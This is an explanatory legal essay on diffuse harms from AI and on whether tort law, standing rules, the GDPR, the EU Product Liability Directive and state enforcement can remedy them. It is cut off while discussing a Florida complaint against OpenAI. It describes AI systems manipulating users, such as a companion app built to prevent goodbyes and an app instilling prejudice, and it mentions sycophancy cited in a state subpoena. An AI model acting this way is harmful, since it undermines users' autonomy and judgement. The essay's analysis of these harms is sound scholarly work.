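# Diffuse harms from AI and the limits of protected legal interests

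## What a protected legal interest is, and how a harm can have no victim

A protected legal interest is something a legal system guards, so harming it can be grounds for a claim, a penalty or an order. Bodily health is the clearest example, and others include property, reputation, privacy and equal treatment. In most disputes over harmful technology, someone shows that a product or decision damaged one of these interests, and a court or agency responds.

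Artificial intelligence (AI) may also cause damage that doesn't fit this pattern well. Public knowledge may get worse, or people may lose the ability to do tasks they hand over to machines, and nobody can say when the damage happened, who caused it and how much was lost. Here, a diffuse harm is one spread over so many people, so long a time or so many causes that no identifiable victim has a loss worth suing over. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether and how the law should respond to such harms.

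### From a bad effect to a legal wrong

Suppose a delivery driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's arm. The law protects an interest in bodily health, and the cyclist is the bearer of that interest. The fracture sets the interest back. The driver caused the fracture, and a court can provide a remedy by ordering him or his employer to pay her. A claim normally needs all five of these elements: interest, bearer, setback, cause and remedy.

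The best-known account of the first three comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he says that one person harms another by invading one of the other's interests, and that people have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, meaning they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. He separates welfare interests, such as health and enough money, which people need whatever their goals are, from ulterior interests, which are the goals themselves, such as raising a family or writing a book. An earthquake can do enormous harm in the everyday sense, but the usual legal sense of harm requires the invasion of an interest, and only human beings can invade one.

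The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains how Feinberg defined harm in his 1984 book *Harm to Others*. For the purpose of deciding what the criminal law may forbid, he counted a setback to a person's interests as harm only if it came from someone else's wrongful act or omission. A professional who loses a tennis tournament has not suffered harm in this sense, and neither has a shopkeeper whose rival drives her out of business with a better product, however terrible that is for her.

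The definition combines harm and wrong, but each can occur without the other. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) gives two AI examples of harm without wrong. In one, software justifiably selects an employee for redundancy. In the other, a system calculates a cancer patient's radiation dose, and the radiation injures the patient's body without wronging the patient. Trespass can be a wrong without harm. A stranger who enters an empty house without permission, sits there for an hour and leaves everything as it was does no damage, but the common law still lets the owner sue. The distinction matters for AI because some of the disputed effects look like losses that nobody wrongfully inflicted, while others look like mistreatment that left no measurable loss.

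A second difficulty is that the word "setback" implies a baseline against which someone's present condition counts as worse. Feinberg's baseline is how the person would have fared had the act not occurred. Diberardino and colleagues list the standard objections, which are that this test misses a harm that happens to prevent a greater one and that it has trouble with people who have adapted to their losses and no longer feel them. The problem with adaptation is rooted in Feinberg's own theory, which ties ulterior interests to desires. "If our wants were to change," he writes, "our interests would too." He therefore accepts that corrupting a person's character harms that person only if he or she already cared about being good.

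Applied to AI, this has the awkward result that an influence which slowly changes what someone wants could leave her no worse off by the standard of her new wants. A student who never cared about writing well would likewise lose nothing by never learning to. Classing some mental abilities as welfare interests avoids this result, because in Feinberg's theory welfare interests, such as health, can be good for people who do not want them. He later gave this reading some support by naming "intellectual acuity" and a tolerable social environment among the things in which humans can have an interest. His theory can therefore cover most of what worries people about AI, much more than legal systems can.

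### Lists and open doors

Section 823(1) of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* makes people liable if they intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injure another's life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right". Section 823(2) also makes them liable for breaching a statute intended to protect another person. Section 823(1) does not list financial loss alone, so a claimant who has lost only money must rely on such a statute, a contract or some other provision.

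The list of protected interests can lead to harsh results. According to Wurmnest and Goemann's survey of German tort law, relatives of someone killed in an accident could once claim for pain and suffering only if they proved harm to their own rights under section 823(1), and grief alone was not enough. Legislators took up older proposals for bereavement damages only after a co-pilot deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps in 2015 and two trains collided in Bavaria the next year.

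Judges can also expand the list of protected interests without new legislation. In a judgment available in English from the German Law Archive, the Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether the destruction of a man's frozen sperm was a physical injury. The appeal court had held that it was not, which would have ruled out damages for pain and suffering. The Federal Court called that view too narrow. It treated the right to one's own body as part of a general right of personality, and so interpreted "physical injury" broadly.

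Parliament can impose a duty without granting a private claim for its breach. Germany's supply chain act requires companies to check their suppliers and puts a federal agency in charge of enforcement, but under one of its clauses, a breach of those duties cannot be the basis of civil liability. According to the commentary *Legislation*, the drafters wanted to keep the duties from counting as protective norms under section 823(2). Much AI regulation depends on this separation between prohibiting a harm and granting a right to sue over it.

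Common-law countries such as England have no such list for negligence, and their courts ask instead whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), where a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer that allegedly contained a dead snail, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes such a duty to consumers with whom it has no contract. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", meaning those whom their acts affect so closely that they ought to have them in mind. This principle is general enough to cover new kinds of case, but later courts have limited it, especially in claims for purely financial loss and for distress short of psychiatric illness. The claimant must also always prove actual damage. A loss that the whole public shares is hard to claim for under either the German approach,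 which looks at what was lost, or the common-law approach, which looks at how closely the two parties were connected.

### Who may come to court

Standing is the rule on who may bring a matter to court, and it often requires a personal, concrete injury. United States federal courts apply a strict version, which Justice Antonin Scalia (1992) set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*. The plaintiff must have suffered an "injury in fact", meaning the invasion of a legally protected interest that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a favourable judgment must be likely to redress it.

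Conservation groups had sued over a rule that excused American agencies from consulting on endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two members testified about their interest in the animals. One had travelled to Egypt and hoped to see the Nile crocodile, and the other had been to Sri Lanka and wanted to return to see elephants and leopards, but could not say when. Scalia accepted that wanting to see an animal is an interest the courts recognise. But a plaintiff had to be "among the injured", and "some day" intentions were not enough to show that the two women were. The statute allowed "any person" to sue, but Scalia held that a federal court could not hear a complaint about the government's failure to follow the law if every citizen could make it equally.

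A grievance fails when it belongs to everyone and to no one in particular. The number of victims was not the obstacle, since Scalia expressly set aside mass fraud and mass accidents, where many people each suffer a concrete injury.

Nearly thirty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a private company and its database in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, sold an alert that flagged customers as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

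The justices held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 could sue over the company's careless procedures. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to outside businesses, which resembled defamation, a harm courts have long recognized. The other 6,332 had the same false suggestion in their files, but nobody outside the company had received it in the period at issue. "No concrete harm, no standing," the majority wrote. Physical and financial injuries easily qualify as concrete. An intangible injury must closely resemble a harm that courts have traditionally recognized, such as damage to reputation, disclosure of private information or intrusion on someone's seclusion.

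In its TransUnion decision, the U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the point with a factory that pollutes land in Maine. The landowner may sue, but a resident of Hawaii may not, even if Congress passes a statute allowing her to. Congress may give legal status to a harm that already exists, but it may not "simply enact an injury into existence". A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can support a request for a court order to stop the conduct, but the majority was persuaded that risk alone cannot support damages. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reported that Justice Clarence Thomas, joined in dissent by the court's three liberals, thought TransUnion's conduct was the kind that "has long merited legal redress".

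These rulings bind federal courts, and American states set their own rules on who may sue. Still, they show how hard it is to sue over a diffuse harm. Even if a legislature let every citizen sue over, say, the state of public knowledge, the objection in the Hawaii example would apply.

### Four diffuse harms

Four such harms recur in the debate about AI. The illustrations below are invented, and the evidence on whether the effects occur on a scale that matters differs a good deal from one harm to the next.

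*Epistemic degradation* is a decline in how well a population forms, checks and shares true beliefs. For example, a father looks up the dose of a fever medicine and finds a dozen machine-written pages that copy one another and contradict the medicine's leaflet. He works out the right dose, but doesn't bother to check the next time.

*Gradual manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement in many small steps, none of them harmful enough to notice. For example, the makers of a companion app might tune it for longer sessions, so that it answers every goodbye with another question. After a year, a user might be talking to it for two hours a night and have quit her choir.

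*Skill erosion* means losing a human ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. For example, a trainee surveyor has software write all his reports. After five years, he can sign a report but can't write one himself or spot the errors in one the software wrote.

*Aggregate disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate decisions to delegate to AI. For example, a town's housing office, largest employer and main bank might each let software make the first decision on applications. Once the staff who used to overrule the software retire, a resident with a good case can no longer find anyone with the authority to approve their application.

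The cyclist's claim has five elements, and different ones are missing in each of these stories. The father cannot say which of the dozen pages misled him, so he cannot identify a cause. The app involves one company and one user, but she did not lose much on any single evening. The trainee never had the skill he might complain of losing, and he chose the software himself. The resident could perhaps challenge her own refusal, but the wider loss, that people in the town no longer run its institutions, is no more hers than anyone else's.

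### Smuha's three types of harm

That last distinction is central to an influential argument by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha in *Beyond the individual* (2021). Smuha sorts the harms of AI by whose interest they set back, and uses a biased facial recognition system as her example. If the system leads to wrongful discrimination against a person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to everyone in the group. Societal harm is the setback to an interest that society holds as a whole, here the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. People whom the system never scans share that interest, so the sum of individual losses does not capture the societal harm.

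Her other examples follow the same pattern. A campaign that uses voters' personal data to manipulate them harms both those voters and the integrity of the election. When officials rely on software they cannot assess, a citizen may get a wrong decision, and the damage to the rule of law also affects people who never applied for anything.

Smuha adopts Feinberg's definition of harm, which includes the word "wrongful", and Diberardino and colleagues criticize her for conflating harm and wrong. As a reading of Feinberg, the criticism is only partly fair, since he combined the two himself when he wrote about the limits of criminal law. But it does expose a gap, because calling an institution's decline a societal harm in Smuha's sense assumes that somebody acted wrongfully, which is in dispute when thousands of lawful choices produced the decline.

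Her three obstacles concern the individual who might have brought the case. She calls the first the *knowledge gap problem*. AI systems are opaque and companies seldom disclose how they use them, so people do not know that a system harmed them or cannot prove it. In the *threshold problem*, they know about the harm, but their loss is too small to justify the cost of a challenge. In the *egocentrism problem*, they consent to the practice in return for some private gain. Their consent also makes it harder for third parties to act on their behalf, and it does not help the other people whom the practice affects.

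To see how serious the threshold problem is, suppose an AI shopping assistant steers its 50 million users towards slightly worse deals, costing each of them 4 euros.

| Invented example | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loss per user | €4 |
| Number of users | 50 million |
| Total loss | €200 million |
| Cost of bringing one claim | €5,000 |
| Cost if every user sued separately | €250 billion |

A user who sues and wins 4 euros, but bears her own costs of 5,000 euros, ends up 4,996 euros poorer. Making the loser pay the winner's costs barely helps. If she recovers her costs when she wins and loses only her own 5,000 euros when she doesn't, suing is worth it only if her chance of winning exceeds 5,000/5,004, or about 99.92 per cent. If a hundred people sue anyway and win, the company pays them 400 euros in compensation, plus costs, and keeps nearly all of the 200 million.

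If users pooled their claims and the cost stayed at 5,000 euros, 1,250 of them, or one in 40,000, would be enough to break even. In practice a joint claim costs far more than a single one, but the 200 million euros at stake could cover that. The threshold problem is therefore easiest to solve when the harm is collective in Smuha's sense and a court can add up the money lost. Pooling does not help users who never learn that they overpaid. It also does not help if the assistant damaged users' habit of comparing prices for themselves, or the public's ability to find out which products are any good, because a court then has no monetary losses to add up.

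*Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024) raises a more radical doubt about this vocabulary. It argues that European data protection law and the EU's AI Act sort problems into risks, harms and damage before anyone has looked closely at what troubles the people affected. It draws on the philosopher John Dewey's idea that people feel a problem before they can state it. This seems more useful to legislators than to judges, who cannot award damages for unease. But it does give a reason not to assume that the current list of protected interests covers everything that can go wrong.

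### The competing answers

There are six main views on how the law should respond to diffuse harms. The first is that existing private claims, such as those in negligence, consumer law and data protection, can be extended to cover them, much as the German court extended "physical injury". The second is that public authorities should act, since they can sue on everyone's behalf without having suffered a loss themselves. The third is that AI and platform regulation, especially in the European Union, already protects society as a whole. The fourth, Smuha's, is that society needs a legal interest of its own, on the model of environmental law. The fifth is that individual rights should be extended to give people enforceable claims over their own minds and over access to knowledge. The sixth, held by sceptics, is that the law should leave some diffuse harms alone, either because they are an acceptable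 result of free choices or because a legal remedy would do more damage than the harm.

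## The view that private claims can stretch to cover these harms

Supporters of the first view begin with the fact that courts have often awarded money for losses that nobody could see or price, usually after refusing at first. In 1888 the Privy Council, then the highest court for Britain's colonies, rejected a claim by a woman who fell ill from shock when a gatekeeper let her carriage onto a railway crossing and a train narrowly missed it. Thirteen years later an English court accepted a similar claim from a pregnant barmaid after a horse-drawn van crashed into her pub without touching her.

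Privacy claims developed in a similar way. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that the common law already protected people's private lives, although no court had yet put it that way. Over the following decades, American judges turned the idea into claims that people could bring. The majority in TransUnion relied on a tradition not much more than a century old when it listed disclosure of private information among the harms that courts have traditionally recognised.

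The closest precedent for the worries about AI is probably *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000). A council's educational psychologist had failed to notice a girl's severe dyslexia, and she left school without the help she needed. The House of Lords restored her award of damages, and Lord Slynn accepted that a lower level of achievement, leading to lost wages, could count as damage. If a court can award damages for literacy that a child never acquired, it could perhaps do the same for the trainee surveyor who never learned to write a report. But he would have a stronger claim against the firm that undertook to train him than against the software company, which made him no such promise.

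A private claim also needs no new agency or statute, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to look for harm before it releases a product. Which harms such a claim can cover depends on the existing interest the claimant relies on.

### Mental health

In an English negligence claim for purely mental harm, the claimant must prove a recognised psychiatric illness, as well as a duty of care, a careless act and a causal link. Grief, worry and unhappiness are not enough. American claimants can sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress without a diagnosis, but they must show extreme and outrageous conduct and severe distress.

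These claims can cover gradual manipulation once it has made someone ill. The companion-app user who quit her choir has no case, but she may have one if she later develops clinical depression and can trace it to the app. Requiring an illness is sensible because a diagnosis gives the court a check on the claimant's own account, but it excludes every earlier stage of the harm. The other three diffuse harms rarely cause psychiatric illness.

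### Autonomy

English courts have occasionally awarded damages for the loss of a choice. In *Rees v Darlington* (2003), a surgeon negligently performed a sterilisation on a severely visually impaired woman, who then had a healthy son. The House of Lords refused her the cost of raising him but awarded £15,000 because the hospital had denied her the chance to live as she had planned. The award did not establish a general right to damages for lost autonomy. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), the Court of Appeal refused a separate sum for that loss to the estate of a man who died after a heart operation whose risks his doctors had not properly explained.

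The older law of undue influence comes closer to covering gradual manipulation. A court can undo a gift or contract if one person gained it by abusing a hold over another. *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) concerned a woman who had given her fortune to a religious sisterhood while under its superior's influence. The judges thought she could have reclaimed what was left, but most held that she had waited too long, about six years after leaving. The doctrine could help a user cancel a subscription that a companion app coaxed her into. But it returns property, and it can't return the two years of evenings she spent on the app. People who are influenced gradually are also likely to notice late, as Miss Allcard did.

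Autonomy is therefore the interest that best fits gradual manipulation and, arguably, skill erosion, but it also supports the weakest claim.

### Privacy and control of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further, because it compensates people for "non-material" damage, such as distress. The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023), usually called *Österreichische Post*. From 2017, Austria's postal company used an algorithm to sort the population by likely political leanings. One man learned that the company had linked him closely to a particular party. He had not consented, felt upset and exposed, and sought €1,000 in compensation. The court held that compensation requires a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them, so a breach alone is not enough. The damage need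 not meet any threshold of seriousness, and national law determines the amount.

The company had not passed its guess to anyone else. In TransUnion, 6,332 claimants lost because their information had not been shared, but the Austrian could still recover if he proved that he had been upset.

A commentator in EU Law Live thought the judges could have been much clearer about what non-material damage is. Later cases partly clarified this. In December 2023, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage. The following month it held that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough, in a case where staff at a German electronics shop had given one customer's paperwork to another and recovered it within half an hour. In October 2024 it accepted that even a temporary loss of control over one's data can qualify, if the claimant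 proves some actual damage, however small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this in November 2024 to a mass leak of Facebook users' details, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control alone.

The UK Supreme Court had taken a much stricter line in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent in 2011 and 2012. He proposed the same damages for each user and suggested £750, which would have totalled about £3 billion. To avoid having to assess millions of claims individually, he argued that each user had lost control of their data and that this loss was itself damage.

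Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the argument. The Data Protection Act 1998 provided compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, and Lloyd had not tried to prove either for any individual. A court also could not award everyone the same amount without knowing how much Google had tracked each user. Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google broke the law and left users to prove their own losses afterwards, but that second stage would have cost more than it was worth, and no investor would have funded it. Pooling claims was the remedy for Smuha's threshold problem, but it failed here because the court required individual proof.

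The decision concerned an Act that Parliament has since replaced, so it doesn't settle every claim under the UK's current rules. But English judges have remained wary of such claims. *GDPR compensation claims*, a post on the English legal blog Panopticon from the week of the Austrian ruling, described a series of cases in which judges doubted that the alleged harm was serious enough to deserve compensation.

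American scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove make the fullest argument that private claims can cover diffuse harms. Their *Privacy Harms* (2022) lists harms that courts tend to overlook, including psychological harm and harm to autonomy, a category that includes manipulation and loss of control. They note that a single misuse of data may do a person little harm, while the same misuse by hundreds of companies harms her a lot. They also argue that courts should not always require proof of harm, particularly when a lawsuit is meant to deter a company rather than compensate a victim.

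That last step is persuasive as policy, but accepting it means giving up part of the view it is meant to support. A lawsuit that needs no victim's loss closely resembles public enforcement run by a private person, and after TransUnion the federal courts will not hear it as a claim for damages. The GDPR has a more modest version. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, a person can seek an injunction without proving damage but must prove damage to get compensation, which cannot include a sum to punish the company.

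Data protection law can cover gradual manipulation when a company unlawfully uses someone's personal data to steer them. It also lets the applicant to the town's housing office contest a decision made by software alone, but not the wider loss of human control over the town's institutions. It doesn't help the father with the contradictory pages about fever medicine, because those pages contain no personal data.

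### Safety from defective products

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, and it cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, but the limit rises to 25 years if the symptoms of an injury are slow to emerge.

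Claimants also get help with proof. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that courts must be able to order companies to present evidence in an understandable form. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The weak point is the list of damage in Article 6, which has only three entries:

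- death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

The Directive covers psychological damage only if it is medically certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The Directive therefore solves some of the problems of slow and opaque harm, but only for people who develop a medical condition or whose property or data is damaged.

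Claims over epistemic degradation face a further obstacle. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive likewise states that information is not a product. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information or a software malfunction. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that they will also have to work out more generally which software errors justify compensation.

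Not every country has transposed the directive into national law. In late summer Reed Smith counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. The new rules also cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so the older law continues to govern assistants already on sale, unless a later change is substantial enough to make one a new product.

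A second EU proposal would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described renewed calls for such a law in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that members of the European Parliament were split, and quoted a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But an exploding charger causes harm at a specific time and place to an identifiable victim, and diffuse harms often lack these features.

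### Liability despite compliance

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, argues that liability should depend on the harm a company does, not on whether it complied with formal rules. At present, a company that has written its privacy policy, carried out its impact assessment and appointed a data protection officer usually avoids liability, even if people are later harmed. He compares this with driving, where a motorist who keeps to the speed limit and has working headlights can still be liable in negligence, because no legislature can foresee every way of causing a crash.

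Cofone argues, for three reasons, that user consent cannot fill the gap. Companies use AI to infer things that people never disclosed, and people can't agree in advance to inferences they can't predict. Data about one person also reveals something about similar people, including those who never used the service. And AI systems now make decisions that people used to make, such as who gets a loan, which shifts power to developers and makes users' own choices matter less.

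Cofone also criticises the "privacy fallacy", his term for believing that privacy is an important social value but that its loss matters only when it causes financial or other tangible harm. In his account, privacy also protects autonomy, which he describes as the ability to function without behavioural manipulation.

Cofone's proposal would remove a real obstacle, because many of the companies in question will have broken no specific rule. But his principle only settles what counts as a wrong, and a court would still have to find the injury. In the driving analogy, a crash has injured someone, so negligence law can deal with even a driver who seemed careful. It gives courts much less guidance when the complaint is that millions of people have become slightly worse at checking facts.

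Pfeiffer (2023), in *First, Do No Harm*, a policy report from Rutgers University, proposes legislation that would add "algorithmic harm" as an injury under negligence and product liability and let third parties bring class actions on behalf of society at large. His definition, which he credits to ChatGPT, covers unintended negative effects, consequences or biases arising from algorithms. He wants to exclude minor annoyances, but the definition is so broad that a judge could not tell which effects to exclude. Because the proposal depends on new legislation, it offers little support for the view that existing claims will stretch to cover these harms.

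### How American claims fare

*Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2023) tests whether private claims can cover these harms. The three University of Washington researchers held a workshop with ten experts in computing and law, wrote five scenarios about generative AI, and assessed each against seven kinds of legal claim. They assumed that Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, would not protect AI companies.

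Even with that assumption, they rated 26 of the 35 combinations "unlikely" to succeed and the other nine "maybe". Three of the "maybe" ratings went to privacy laws, more than to any other claim. None went to the US Constitution or civil rights laws, largely because these restrain governments and certain kinds of institution, not private software companies in general.

In one scenario, which resembles gradual manipulation, a free education app quietly encourages distrust of gay and transgender people, and some of the students who use it attack marchers at a parade. A defamation claim fails because the app doesn't name an individual or a very small group. A product liability claim might work for the injured marchers if they can show that the attacks resulted from the app's bias and not only from the students' own decisions. In another scenario, a user becomes obsessed with an AI replica of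 a former partner, withdraws from other people and is hospitalized after self-harm. A product liability claim might work here too.

These are the only two scenarios that involve physical danger and the only ones in which Cheong and colleagues gave product liability any chance of success. Someone who only absorbed the app's prejudices would have no claim. The ratings are predictions by three authors, with comments from three outside lawyers, so they are weaker evidence than court judgments would be. But the pattern matches the rules in Europe. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) finds much the same in insurance, where private cover works best if insurers can identify the victims and measure the loss, and works poorly for slow, widely shared damage.

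### A case with no diagnosis

Suppose Karin, who manages a small hotel in Bremen, starts using a newly released AI assistant in January 2027. For two years she consults it about suppliers, staff rotas, guests' complaints and her mother's care. By 2029 she can hardly choose between two quotes without it. Her doctor finds no illness, and she can't point to any money she has lost.

To make her claim as strong as possible, suppose also that she took a test of practical judgement for a management course in 2026 and that her score has since fallen sharply. Suppose too that the court accepts that her heavy use of AI caused the fall, although whether it really has this effect depends on the evidence on skill loss.

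Karin's first claim is for injury to health under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code. German courts expect a condition that medicine would treat as an illness, and she has none. *Phelps* would be her best foreign precedent, but the psychologist in that case had undertaken to assess a particular child. The assistant's maker undertook to answer Karin's questions, not to preserve her ability to answer them herself.

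Karin could turn to the general right of personality, the closest thing to a claim for autonomy. German courts count it as "another right" under the same section and award money for serious interference with it. But Karin opened the app herself each time, and nobody deceived or pressed her, so she cannot identify an interference even though she suffered a setback.

A GDPR claim requires a breach. Suppose she discovers that the company kept her conversations longer than it should have. She might recover a small sum for her distress about that, perhaps about €100, as in the Facebook case. But her judgement would have declined just as much if the company had deleted every conversation on time, so the breach did not cause the loss she cares about.

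The Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove fault and could help her with technical evidence. Her claim would still fail on damage, because her condition is not medically recognised. If she had a diagnosis, the next question would be whether the product was defective. The test is the safety that the public at large may expect, and the company would reply that its product gave good advice throughout. The company could also ask the court to reduce her compensation, arguing that she was careless to rely on the product so heavily. If she had used three companies' assistants, she would need a way to divide responsibility among them, such as market-share liability.

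| Karin's claim | Where it fails | What might rescue it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to health | No recognised illness | A diagnosis, and a duty to protect her abilities |
| Autonomy | No interference with her choices | Proof that the company deceived her or designed the assistant to make her dependent |
| Data protection | The breach did not cause the decline | Unlawful profiling that deepened her reliance |
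| Defective product | Not a listed type of damage | A diagnosis, and proof of a defect |

Judges could more plausibly close the first of these gaps than the others. The Federal Court of Justice once read "physical injury" broadly enough to include the loss of stored sperm, and it could read "health" to include a large, measurable loss of mental ability. It could not do the same with the Directive, which limits compensation to its three types of damage and forbids member states to go further under its rules, though it leaves other national claims alone. If the court read "health" this broadly, Karin would have an injury, and the next question would be whether the maker of an assistant must take care that its customers can manage without the assistant.

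Very few users could bring a claim like hers, because very few will have taken a test before they started using the assistant. A court that followed *Lloyd* would require each user to prove her own decline, and a suit by a public authority might be the only affordable way to combine their losses. If Karin won, her damages would cover only the harm to her. The guests and staff affected by her decisions would get nothing, and neither would a town where most managers had come to rely on the same assistant.

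## The view that public authorities can sue on everyone's behalf

Karin's claims failed because she could not show a loss of her own that the law recognises. A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of an American state, sues in the state's name to enforce its laws and protect the public, so the case does not need a plaintiff like Karin. State courts also set their own rules on who may sue, so TransUnion does not bar such a case there. Supporters of public enforcement see these suits as the obvious response to diffuse harm, because the attorney general represents everyone who shares the loss.

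Attorneys general rely mainly on two areas of law, public nuisance and consumer protection.

### A right common to the public

Public nuisance began in medieval England as a crime, and many early cases concerned people who blocked the king's highway or built on his land. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, gives the usual American definition, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. An interference can be unreasonable because it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, because a statute already forbids the conduct, or because the effect is lasting and the defendant knows or should know about it. The state must also show that the defendant caused the interference.

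A private person can usually claim damages only for a harm that differs in kind from everyone else's. If a haulage firm's lorries block a road, a commuter who loses an hour can't sue, because all the other commuters lost an hour too. A cyclist who rides into one of the lorries can sue, and the state can ask a court to order the road cleared.

The hard part is identifying the public right. In the *Restatement*'s example, pollution that stops a hundred landowners from using a stream's water on their own land causes a hundred private injuries, but pollution that kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish is a public nuisance. Smuha distinguishes collective from societal harm in much the same way.

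The House of Lords took a similar approach in *R v Rimmington* (2005), a criminal case about a man who had posted 538 packages, many of them racist, to people around Britain. The Lords held that this was not a public nuisance, because each recipient suffered separately and the community suffered no common injury. OpenAI could make the same argument about harms from ChatGPT's millions of separate conversations.

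### Unfair and deceptive practices

Every American state has a consumer protection statute, and many resemble the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. An attorney general usually doesn't have to find a customer who believed the claim, which makes deception the easiest case for a state to prove. But if a company advertises a harmful assistant as safe, the violation is the advertisement rather than the harm, so the company could keep selling the same assistant with a frank warning.

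Unfairness deals with the harm more directly. Under the test that the FTC adopted in 1980 and Congress wrote into federal law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided it

In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. This removes Smuha's threshold problem, at least for financial harm. The shopping assistant that costs 50 million users 4 euros each would probably satisfy the first condition, although none of them could afford to sue. But the FTC also wrote that emotional and other subjective harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It was mostly concerned with financial loss and risks to health and safety. A measurable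 loss of ability is none of these, so it is uncertain whether it would count.

Of the four diffuse harms, gradual manipulation fits the test best. Suppose a state sues the maker of the companion app that answers every goodbye with another question. The state can look at the design's effect on all users over a year, whereas the woman who quit her choir could only describe her own evenings. If the company compared two versions and kept the one people found harder to leave, its own records would be the best evidence. The company would reply that anyone can close an app, and the state would answer that people cannot reasonably avoid a technique they don't notice.

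Skill erosion is harder to fit under the unfairness test. The trainee surveyor got five years of quick, competent reports, which a court would have to count as a benefit, and he could have limited the harm by writing some of them himself. Worse public knowledge and shrinking human say over institutions mostly hurt people in roles other than as customers of a particular company. The test hardly covers these two harms, so a state would have to turn to nuisance law.

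Public authorities have another advantage over private claimants because they can ask for penalties, which don't depend on what any user lost. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

They can also demand documents before they sue, which helps with Smuha's knowledge gap problem. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, described a subpoena that New York's attorney general served on 12 June for a coalition of 42 states. It covered how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear ("sycophancy"). No user of the companion app could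 get such records without first suing.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General filed the *Complaint* (2026) in a state court on 1 June against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of it concerns deaths, including a 16-year-old's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. But eleven paragraphs concern the state's allegation that "users have lost critical thinking skills", a rare attempt to bring the loss of mental ability before a court.

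In those paragraphs, the state argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create reliance and that reliance weakens the mind. It cites an essay-writing study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other publications as evidence, but it names no Floridian who has lost an ability. A private claim would fail for that reason alone, whereas a state can at least try to prove the harm with research on other people.

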